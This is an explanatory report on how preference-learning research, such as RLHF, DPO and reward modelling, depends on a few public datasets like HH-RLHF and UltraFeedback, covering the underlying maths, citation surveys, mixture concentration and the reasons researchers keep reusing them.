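# The reliance of preference-learning research on a few public datasets

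## What is preference data, and how do models learn from it?

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same request, each labeled to show which response a judge preferred. Developers use it to train language models to give better answers. Researchers have published many methods for learning from such pairs, but they often train on the same few public datasets, as Shen, Sharma and Qin observed in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024). An error or peculiarity in one of those datasets can therefore affect many results, and a method that outperforms others may do so only on those datasets.

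A preference pair has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Suppose the prompt is "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" Response A reads: "Up to a week. Leave them in their shells and refrigerate them within two hours of boiling." Response B reads: "Great question! Eggs are among the most versatile foods in any kitchen, and boiling helps them last. Most people find that theirs keep for about a month, so trust your nose." A judge picks A, so A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one.

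"Chosen" means only better than the alternative. B would have been chosen over a response that recommended keeping eggs for a year. As Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model can learn from comparing responses to a prompt even if all of them are wrong or all of them are right.

The rest of this report refers to two preference datasets more than any others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices between responses from models built by the AI company Anthropic. One part of the dataset covers helpfulness and the other covers harmlessness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset of the same name, which contains about 64,000 prompts with four model responses each. OpenAI's model GPT-4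 scored every response.

### Who judges, and in what form

The judges for HH-RLHF were people, and Bai's team mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Such judgments vary from person to person. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions, so two judges disagree about a quarter of the time.

In AI feedback, a language model judges responses in place of a person. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, used a model's labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Cui and colleagues argued for wider use of AI labels, saying that they are cheap and improve as models do, while human labelling is slow, expensive and limited by what annotators know. To check the AI labels in UltraFeedback, they trained a reward model (a model that gives each response a score) on that dataset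 alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels. It predicted the human choice in 66.8% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Adding human-labelled datasets to the training raised the average to 71.0%, but the gain came entirely from the three test sets whose training data they had added. Accuracy on the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, hardly changed (65.1% against 65.2%). The extra human labels may therefore have helped because they came from the same sources as the tests, rather than because people had made them.

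Judges can either rank responses or rate them. In a ranking, the judge says that A is better than B, and sometimes by how much. In a rating, the judge scores each response separately, perhaps 5 for A and 2 for B. Lambert describes rankings as the common practice, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Most of that detail is lost before training. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly each crowdworker felt, dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Ratings need a further step, binarization, which turns several scored responses into one chosen and one rejected. A simple method, common with UltraFeedback, takes the top-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected, so a pair scored 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 2.

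Several other datasets appear again and again in this literature:

- **TL;DR summaries:** people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI researchers collected.
- **SHP** (Stanford Human Preferences): pairs of answers that Reddit users wrote, with readers' votes as the label.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** comparisons of safer with less safe responses.
- **HelpSteer:** a series from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For its third version professional annotators also wrote down their reasons, according to *RightDiff* (2026), which trains on it.
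- **Chatbot Arena votes:** choices by visitors to a public website that shows two models' responses side by side.

These labels do not all measure the same thing. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) asked a language model to predict SHP labels and told it that Reddit users also upvote what they find interesting or entertaining. A good joke about eggs might therefore beat response A in SHP, but it would probably lose in PKU-SafeRLHF.

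### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a developer needs some link between a choice and a number. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality score, the reward, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

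Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward for response A, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 judges in 100 should pick A. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

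Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the model assumes consistent orderings, but people's preferences are sometimes circular. They may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for friendliness and C to A for detail. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the formula holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt arise independently of each other. It can fail when someone writes the chosen response by correcting the rejected one. When it fails, training finds the closest approximation that the formula allows. The formula can fit well in practice. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities it predicted from score differences closely matched actual choices in held-out helpfulness data.

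A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the preference dataset, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $\phi$ is its adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs. The loss is low when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones. In the egg pair, the model scores A higher by 1, so the loss is 0.31. If it had the order backwards and scored B higher by 1, the loss would be 1.31.

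The trained reward model then replaces the judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about RLHF. For any reward $r$, the language model that best balances high reward against the penalty has the form

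$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy from before training), $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

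$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. The Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. Putting it into the reward model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

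$\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The log ratio $h_\theta$ is positive for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that has become less likely. The loss falls as the chosen response's log ratio increases relative to the rejected one's. If $\beta = 0.1$, and A has become about 55 times as likely as before (a log ratio of 4) and B about 400 times less likely (a log ratio of −6), the expression in brackets after $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, and the loss is again 0.31. Log ratios of −2 and −12 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them, even though A would then have become less likely too. The loss does not determine which other responses gain the probability that A and B lose.

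In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Improving the chosen responses consistently produced better models, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. This is a reason to be cautious about old datasets, because their best responses came from the models available at the time.

### Whose responses are they?

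DPO also made it convenient to train on pairs that somebody else had collected. Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice, reusing public datasets would be preferable to generating and labelling new responses. But DPO assumes that the responses came from the reference model. For responses that came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues proposed first training the reference model on the chosen responses, so that it at least resembles their source.

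Pairs are on-policy when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert notes that the term is stricter in reinforcement learning, where the responses must come from the latest version of the model. If a developer asks the model in training the egg question twice and has a judge compare the answers, the pair is on-policy. An UltraFeedback pair is off-policy for almost any current model, because its responses came from 17 models that existed in 2023. Off-policy pairs are likely to leave some of a model's own habits uncorrected. For example, if the model often opens with "Great question!" and the models behind the dataset did not, the pairs contain little that would discourage it.

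On-policy data mostly works better in experiments, with clear exceptions. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) took UltraFeedback's prompts, sampled five responses to each from a single model, and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed opponent. The win rate rose from 12.6% to 22.4% when the responses were the model's own, but only to about 16% when they came from Google's Gemma or from Mistral. For the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma's responses worked slightly better than its own.

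Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found a sharper reversal. They had one judge model label both UltraFeedback's responses and the trained model's own, so that only the source of the responses differed. Llama-3-8B gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own responses and 3.1 from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr-7B, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from UltraFeedback's. Their explanation is that a model early in preference training needs variety, which other models' responses supply, and later needs quality. If so, a result on a fixed dataset depends partly on how far the model's training had already progressed.

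### What accuracy measures

Researchers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set some pairs aside before training, then count how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. This measure is coarse because a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs, reward models trained on UltraFeedback kept at least 93% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities shrank towards one half.

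A more serious problem is that held-out pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, with the same kinds of prompt, the same responding models and the same judges. Any quirk of the dataset is therefore in the test as well. Length is the simplest example. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that the chosen response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in the helpful part of HH-RLHF, but in only 38% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer responses would beat chance on held-out pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and do worse than chance on PKU-SafeRLHF.

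An out-of-distribution test uses pairs from a different source. Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on each of three helpfulness datasets and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF, helpful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 67.8% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

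The drop along the top row, from 79.3% to 61.0%, overstates the failure because some datasets are harder to predict than others. Reading down a column is fairer, since it compares models on the same dataset. On HH-RLHF's helpful part, a reward model trained on that data reaches 72.6%, nearly 12 points higher than one trained on HelpSteer3. On UltraFeedback, the equivalent gap is about 4 points. The datasets differ in prompts, response length, judges and size, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters most.

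Reward models trained on the same amount of data can perform differently depending on the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and responses. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.2%, compared with 78.4% for SHP, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Transfer can fail even within one dataset. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either the helpful or the harmless part did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful response to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one.

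*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as a language model learns to score highly, it drifts towards styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the preference data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. It also warns that an average can hide systematic reward-model errors on a group of prompts or for a minority of judges.

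## How concentrated is research on a few datasets?

Good evidence shows that HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are popular, but the evidence on how much preference-learning research depends on them is much weaker. The most informative count covers only HH-RLHF, and only papers that cite it. A paper's list of datasets can also mislead, because a large mixture with many sources may get most of its preference pairs from two or three.

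### What researchers report

Shen and colleagues remark that researchers often use "a select few publicly available preference datasets", but they did not count papers to support this. They chose HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF for their own experiments because earlier work had used them frequently. They cited two works as evidence of this, one of which was the paper that introduced HH-RLHF. People who work in the field probably know which datasets are popular, so the remark deserves some weight. But they could not tell from familiarity alone whether those datasets appear in 30% of papers or in 80%.

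The statement also applies only to research that uses public data. Shen and colleagues note that developers of leading models stress the quality of their preference data but reveal little about it. Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 on up to 2.9 million examples, while the four datasets Shen and colleagues studied have 30,000 to 200,000. A dataset that dominates published experiments can therefore have only a small role in commercial models.

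Researchers have many alternatives to HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in a version that covers work up to September 2025, lists 35 datasets for preference training, 26 of them text-only. The list slightly overstates the variety, since HelpSteer has three entries (one for each version) and AlpacaFarm has two (one with human labels and one with GPT-4's). Size does not explain the popularity of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which have about 169,000 and 64,000 rows. The two largest datasets on the list, Stack Exchange Preference and Tasksource, have 10.7 million and 5.1 million.

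### A survey of papers that cite HH-RLHF

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the contents of HH-RLHF and surveyed 100 papers that cite the article by Bai and colleagues. They chose the papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, a ranking based partly on citation counts, venue and publication date. For each paper, they recorded the research area, why it cited the article, and whether it used the dataset.

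They set aside four papers that they could not access or that barely discussed the work. Their published lists sort 95 of the others into four groups:

| What the authors did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited the work in connection with alignment, without using the data | 42 |
| Cited the work in connection with capabilities, without using the data | 37 |
| Used the data for safety research | 8 |
| Used the data to test an optimization method, with no safety aim | 8 |

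Only 16 of the 95 papers, or 17%, used the dataset. The other 79 include OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a general survey of large language models, which cite Bai and colleagues as background. A citation count is therefore a very poor measure of how many people trained on the data. "Used" here covers not only training on the pairs but also testing on them and building a new dataset from them.

Some of the 16 papers were influential. The safety group includes Meta's report on Llama 2 and Alibaba's report on its Qwen models. The optimization group includes the paper on RRHF, a method that trains a language model to rank responses in the order people prefer.

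Chehbouni and colleagues found it intriguing that fewer than half of the surveyed papers were about safety, given that Anthropic had built the dataset partly to make models safer. They write that most authors used it as a benchmark for optimization or cited it as background. Their lists show that background citation was the more common of the two. Among the papers that used the data, safety and optimization were equally common. The exact number of safety papers can't be determined from the lists because "alignment" covers more than safety.

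In optimization papers, researchers mainly use HH-RLHF to test whether a new training method beats an old one. They can do this without looking closely at what the crowdworkers considered harmful, so frequent use of this kind does not show that researchers have checked the dataset.

The survey also found that about half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", as a consequence of making models safer. Bai and colleagues had described the trade-off as a limitation of their dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that later authors came to treat it as inevitable, although it may partly result from oversimplified objectives or low-quality data. If they are right, reliance on one dataset has influenced what researchers believe about safety training as well as how they test methods. But the survey cannot establish this, and Chehbouni and colleagues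 accept that some conflict between the two goals would exist with any dataset.

The 17% figure is a poor guide to preference learning as a whole. Every paper in the sample cites Bai and colleagues, so the survey cannot measure how many preference-learning papers don't mention HH-RLHF. Google Scholar also ranks prominent works higher. Many of these are surveys or reports on general-purpose models, whose authors had no reason to train on a public preference dataset. The rate of use could be much higher among papers that propose new preference-learning methods. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have missed valuable papers that were older or less cited.

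They also report that, as of 2024, HH-RLHF had more than 1,000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models. If 17% of 1,000 citing works used the data, that would be about 170 papers, but this is a rough guess because the most prominent works may not resemble the rest. The model count comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. It leaves out models that were never uploaded there and those whose uploaders didn't name the dataset, and it may include several versions of the same model. The two totals are solid evidence that HH-RLHF reached many people, but weak evidence of concentration, because showing that would require the same totals for UltraFeedback and other datasets.

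### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers still use both datasets. In 2025, Huang and Goyal took their prompts from UltraFeedback, and Sun and colleagues compared the dataset's responses with a model's own. In 2026, Le and colleagues and Pukdee and colleagues each trained reward models on both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, along with other datasets. These examples cannot show how common this is, particularly because researchers who compare datasets tend to include the best-known ones.

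Papers on other subjects are better evidence of this concentration. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how DPO behaves when preference pairs stay on many separate devices. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and consists mainly of proofs about how quickly training converges. For the experiments, Jiang used SHP and HH-RLHF, explaining that two datasets would guard against results peculiar to one. The tests were small, with five simulated users who had 120 pairs each and a language model of only about 82 million parameters. The proofs did not require these two datasets, and Jiang describes the tests as using "standard alignment benchmarks". Relying on familiar data matters less here than in a purely experimental paper, because the proofs would hold even if other pairs had given different experimental results.

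It is also common to use the same dataset at two stages of an experiment, as Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) did in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They wanted to stop reward models from favoring responses merely because they are long, flattering or similar in tone to good ones. They trained their reward models on a mixture of eight public datasets that looked varied, but it included UltraFeedback, which they used again when training language models with those reward models.

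Researchers can also choose from newer collections, including Tülu and Dolci from the Allen Institute for AI, and one that the AI company Skywork assembled for its reward models. Ye and colleagues compared their reward model with 12 others on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. Theirs scored 71.0%, and the strongest of the others, a Skywork model, scored 70.1%. This shows that models trained on newer collections are in use, but not how many other researchers train on the collections themselves. *RightDiff* trains on HelpSteer3, which also suggests that some researchers have moved to newer data.

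### What is inside a large mixture?

A paper that trains on eight datasets seems less dependent on any one of them than a paper that trains on a single dataset. How much less depends on the proportions. Ye and colleagues took their mixture from RLHFlow, an open-source project for training language models from preferences. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe how they assembled the data. The table shows the eight sources that Ye and colleagues list, with the numbers of prompts and the judges from Dong and colleagues:

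| Source | Pairs | Share of pairs | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 42.7% | 63,591 | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20.3% | 76,086 | GPT-4 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 115,396 | 14.5% | 115,092 | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.7% | 31,003 | People |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.7% | 8,592 | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3.4% | 6,975 | People |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | 1.9% | 14,740 | GPT-4 |
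| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | 0.9% | 6,791 | GPT-4 |

UltraFeedback supplies more pairs than the six smallest sources combined. UltraInteract, the second largest, covers complex reasoning tasks and pairs correct steps or solutions with incorrect ones. The two Distilabel datasets, which contain conversations and instructions, together make up less than 3% of the mixture.

A single number can summarize such proportions. The effective number of sources is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

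$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pairs that come from source $i$. If eight sources each supplied one eighth of the pairs, the squared shares would add up to $8 \times (1/8)^2 = 1/8$, and the effective number would be 8. If one source supplied nearly all the pairs, the effective number would be close to 1, however many other sources there were.

For the mixture in the table, the four largest shares are 0.427, 0.203, 0.145 and 0.117. Their squares are about 0.182, 0.041, 0.021 and 0.014. The other four sources add a total of 0.004, so the sum is 0.262 and the effective number is $1/0.262 \approx 3.8$. The mixture is therefore about as concentrated as one with four equal sources. The sum is also the probability that two pairs drawn at random from the mixture come from the same source, about 26%.

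The effective number depends on what one counts, but none of the alternatives below brings it close to the number of sources listed. Dong and colleagues used every possible comparison between responses to a prompt, except ties. Four responses make six possible pairs, and UltraFeedback ended up with about 5.3 pairs per prompt, while HH-RLHF had one. Counted by prompts, HH-RLHF is the largest source, with 36% of the total, UltraFeedback has 20%, and the effective number is 4.3. If one instead took a single pair from each UltraFeedback prompt, as the usual way of binarizing it does, and left the other sources unchanged, UltraFeedback's share of pairs would fall from 43% to 12% and the effective number would rise to 4.9. Dong and colleagues also list CodeUltraFeedback and Argilla-Math. Including these two sources brings the total to 848,965 pairs and gives an effective number of 4.3 by pairs.

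GPT-4 is the listed judge for four of the eight datasets, and those four contain 66% of the pairs. If GPT-4 counts as a single source and each human-labelled dataset as a separate one, the effective number falls to 2.1. This probably overstates the influence of GPT-4's preferences, because many UltraInteract pairs depend on whether an answer is correct. But in UltraFeedback, any systematic preference in GPT-4's judgments would affect hundreds of thousands of pairs in the same direction.

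A wider mixture of datasets can still help. Dong and colleagues trained one reward model on HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and summary comparisons, and another on all ten sources in their list. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the second model was far more accurate on safety (87.8% against 55.0%) and reasoning (86.4% against 62.4%), but the difference on ordinary chat was only three points. Some of the improvement may come from a better starting model, because the narrower mixture was used to train a Llama 2 model and the wider one a newer Llama 3 model. But the narrower mixture had no dataset devoted to safety or reasoning, so the added sources plausibly helped.

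### Less visible routes

Older preference data can also influence a study that does not list it, for example through a reward model. Dong and colleagues trained a language model in several rounds. In each round the model wrote new responses, and a reward model picked the better ones. The resulting pairs were new and on-policy, but the reward model had learned its preferences from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and the other sources in their mixture. Ye and colleagues similarly used their reward models to label responses from Google's Gemma. In such cases a researcher can truthfully report having made a new dataset, even though the labels came from a reward model trained on older data.

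A dataset can also enter an experiment through the starting language model. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat partly on HH-RLHF, and they suggest that a dataset contains less new information for a model that has already learned from it. Anyone who trains that model on other preference data is therefore combining the new data with some HH-RLHF. Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, so their experiment involved both of the most prominent public datasets. Their comparison between sources of responses is still informative because every version started from the same model.

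Some datasets are also built from others. Chehbouni and colleagues looked for open alternatives to Anthropic's HH-RLHF that compare responses on helpfulness and harmlessness, and identified two. One was BeaverTails, which has more than 300,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. The other was a small alignment test in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. BeaverTails was built using Anthropic's data, and the harmlessness examples in the BIG-bench test also came from that data. The BeaverTails team collected new judgments with detailed categories of harm, but testing a model on BeaverTails after training it on HH-RLHF would still not be a fully independent test.

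Datasets can also share a recipe. CodeUltraFeedback has its own programming prompts but follows the same general procedure as UltraFeedback, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Dong and colleagues write that UltraFeedback's way of collecting data influenced many later works. Two datasets that share a recipe may share some of its weaknesses even if they have no prompts in common. Neither a count of sources by name nor the effective number captures this dependence.

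### Machine learning in general

Concentration of this kind is common in machine learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which benchmark datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to Koch's short 2023 summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*. Researchers working on the same task, such as recognizing objects in images, concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets over time, and they often adopted datasets made for other tasks. Across the field, researchers concentrated on datasets from a few elite institutions.

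Preference learning shows some of the same features. Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford and NVIDIA produced several of its best-known datasets. Researchers have also repurposed HH-RLHF. Half of the 16 users in Chehbouni and colleagues' survey used it to test optimization methods unrelated to safety. These parallels make heavy concentration in preference learning more plausible, but Koch and colleagues' study does not measure it, because the period it covers ended before HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback existed.

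Some concentration is useful because, as Koch and colleagues observe, benchmark datasets coordinate researchers around shared problems and let them measure progress. If every team tested its method on different pairs, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the method or from an easier dataset. Concentration becomes a problem when most teams choose the same one or two datasets and then draw conclusions about preference learning in general.

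It is unclear whether anyone has carried out a comparable census of preference-learning papers. Shen and colleagues did not count papers, Chehbouni and colleagues started from citations of one article, and the list by Xiao and colleagues gives the size and type of each dataset but not the number of papers that use it. A proper census would start with all the papers from a given period that train or test on preference data, including those that use only private data. For each paper, it would need to record:

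- **The role of each dataset.** Some authors train a reward model on the pairs, some train a language model on them, some take only the prompts, and some use the pairs as a test.
- **The version.** "HH-RLHF" may mean the whole dataset or only its helpful part, as in the RLHFlow mixture. "UltraFeedback" may mean one pair per prompt or more than five.
- **The proportions in any mixture.** A dataset that supplies 1% of the pairs should not count as much as one that supplies 43%.
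- **The ancestry of the data and models.** This includes the sources behind any reward model that labelled new pairs, and any preference data that went into the starting model.
- **The importance of the dataset to the conclusion.** A paper that proves a theorem and adds a small test on HH-RLHF depends on it far less than a paper whose only evidence is a better score on HH-RLHF.

One could use these records to calculate what share of papers would have no experimental support for their main claim without HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and to check whether that share has fallen since newer datasets appeared.

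## Why do researchers keep choosing the same datasets?

New human preference data costs too much for most researchers, so they reuse public data. Timing, rather than cost, helps explain why they so often pick HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Each dataset was available when researchers needed one for an influential paper, and later researchers and developers of training software copied the choice. Researchers also have a good reason to keep using a familiar dataset, because it lets them compare their results with earlier ones.

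### What new human data costs

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a contract with a company that supplies human labels. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions for the annotators, then the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. The buyer uses the first batches to refine the instructions and can expect to discard more of this early data than of later data for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

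A team that buys preference data but cannot train on each batch as it arrives cannot tell the vendor what to change, and the data becomes outdated while it sits unused. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data likely never reaches a final model. Supply is also an obstacle because vendors have limited capacity and favor large budgets and well-known brands, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly.

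Even a successful purchase may not add to the public supply, because vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. Some buyers do publish their data. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert cites No Robots, which a team at Hugging Face bought, but it consists of human-written answers rather than preference pairs.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In a lecture, Lambert instead says "very few" do, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Researchers who want documented human labels therefore have few options, which helps explain why a dataset from 2022 is still in use.

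AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. In November 2024, Lambert discussed the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models on *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The institute had access to the equivalent of a few thousand high-end GPUs (the chips that train language models), but Lambert said it could not afford human preference labels. He guessed that the team had spent more than $50,000 on an AI judge and that human judges would have cost millions.

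Tülu 3 followed UltraFeedback's procedure but included responses from its own models. Lambert described the improvement over ready-made public data as meaningful but only a few percent. A university group might reasonably accept a slightly worse model to avoid the expense and effort of making its own data.

Cheaper ways to make new pairs now exist. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response, without a judge. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an even simpler method, which uses a larger model's response as the chosen one and a smaller model's as the rejected one. In one test, the two were Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, which scored 75.7% and 44.4% on grade-school math problems. DPO on their pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, even though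 neither smaller model was better at math than the model being trained. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of new human data, but a weaker one for the continued use of UltraFeedback.

### How DPO and Zephyr spread the two datasets

HH-RLHF had an early advantage because its conversations covered subjects from astrophysics to relationship advice. People's comparisons of TL;DR summaries, which date from 2020, cover only one task. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on both datasets and on film reviews that a program had labelled as positive or negative. Of the three, only HH-RLHF resembled everyday use of a chatbot.

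"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to the dataset's test prompts with the responses human annotators had preferred. DPO, the method the paper introduced, was the only computationally efficient method tested that improved on the preferred responses.

Later papers have kept much of this design. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (November 2026) tests its method on 500 prompts from the HH-RLHF test set, with a Qwen model as the judge. Some papers state that they took their choice of dataset from earlier work. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) follows a 2024 paper by Khanov and colleagues in using a cleaned copy of HH-RLHF, and describes the dataset as "one of the most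 widely used benchmarks for alignment research".

UltraFeedback spread a little later. DPO was easy to add to existing software because its loss function takes four to six lines of code, according to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*. But Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that researchers did not find data and settings that made it work well until about the fall of 2023. He credits two models released that fall, Zephyr and Tülu 2, with opening "the floodgates" of research on the method.

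*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback. The resulting model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and had learned from a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had also labelled Zephyr's training data, so the comparison may have favored Zephyr. Even so, the result suggested that a small team could build a competitive chatbot without any human labels.

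Tunstall and colleagues also published their code, processed data, settings and tutorials, so other researchers could repeat the work or change one part of it. Lambert co-authored the Zephyr paper and worked on Tülu, so his history is a participant's account, but later papers are consistent with it. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the Zephyr team's version of UltraFeedback and introduce it as the data used to train Zephyr. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey from October 2026, introduces the dataset in the same way and still gives Zephyr as an example of a state-of-the-art chat model, three years after the model's release.

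### Defaults in training software

Many researchers, including the Zephyr team and Afzali's team, have trained models with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The library's DPO guide, *DPO Trainer*, opens with a short program that trains a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, and later examples load the same data. The guide also lists more than ten alternatives to the standard DPO loss, which a user can select by changing one setting. Changing the dataset is easy if the new one has the right format, but otherwise the user must write a function to convert it. The simplest course for someone studying loss functions is therefore to keep the same dataset.

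In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the quickstart command for training a reward model also uses UltraFeedback. TRL's example scripts use HH-RLHF for CPO, a relative of DPO, and UltraFeedback for another method, BCO. The *Qwen3 DPO training guide* for VeOmni, a different library, uses the same small Qwen model and copy of UltraFeedback as TRL's guide.

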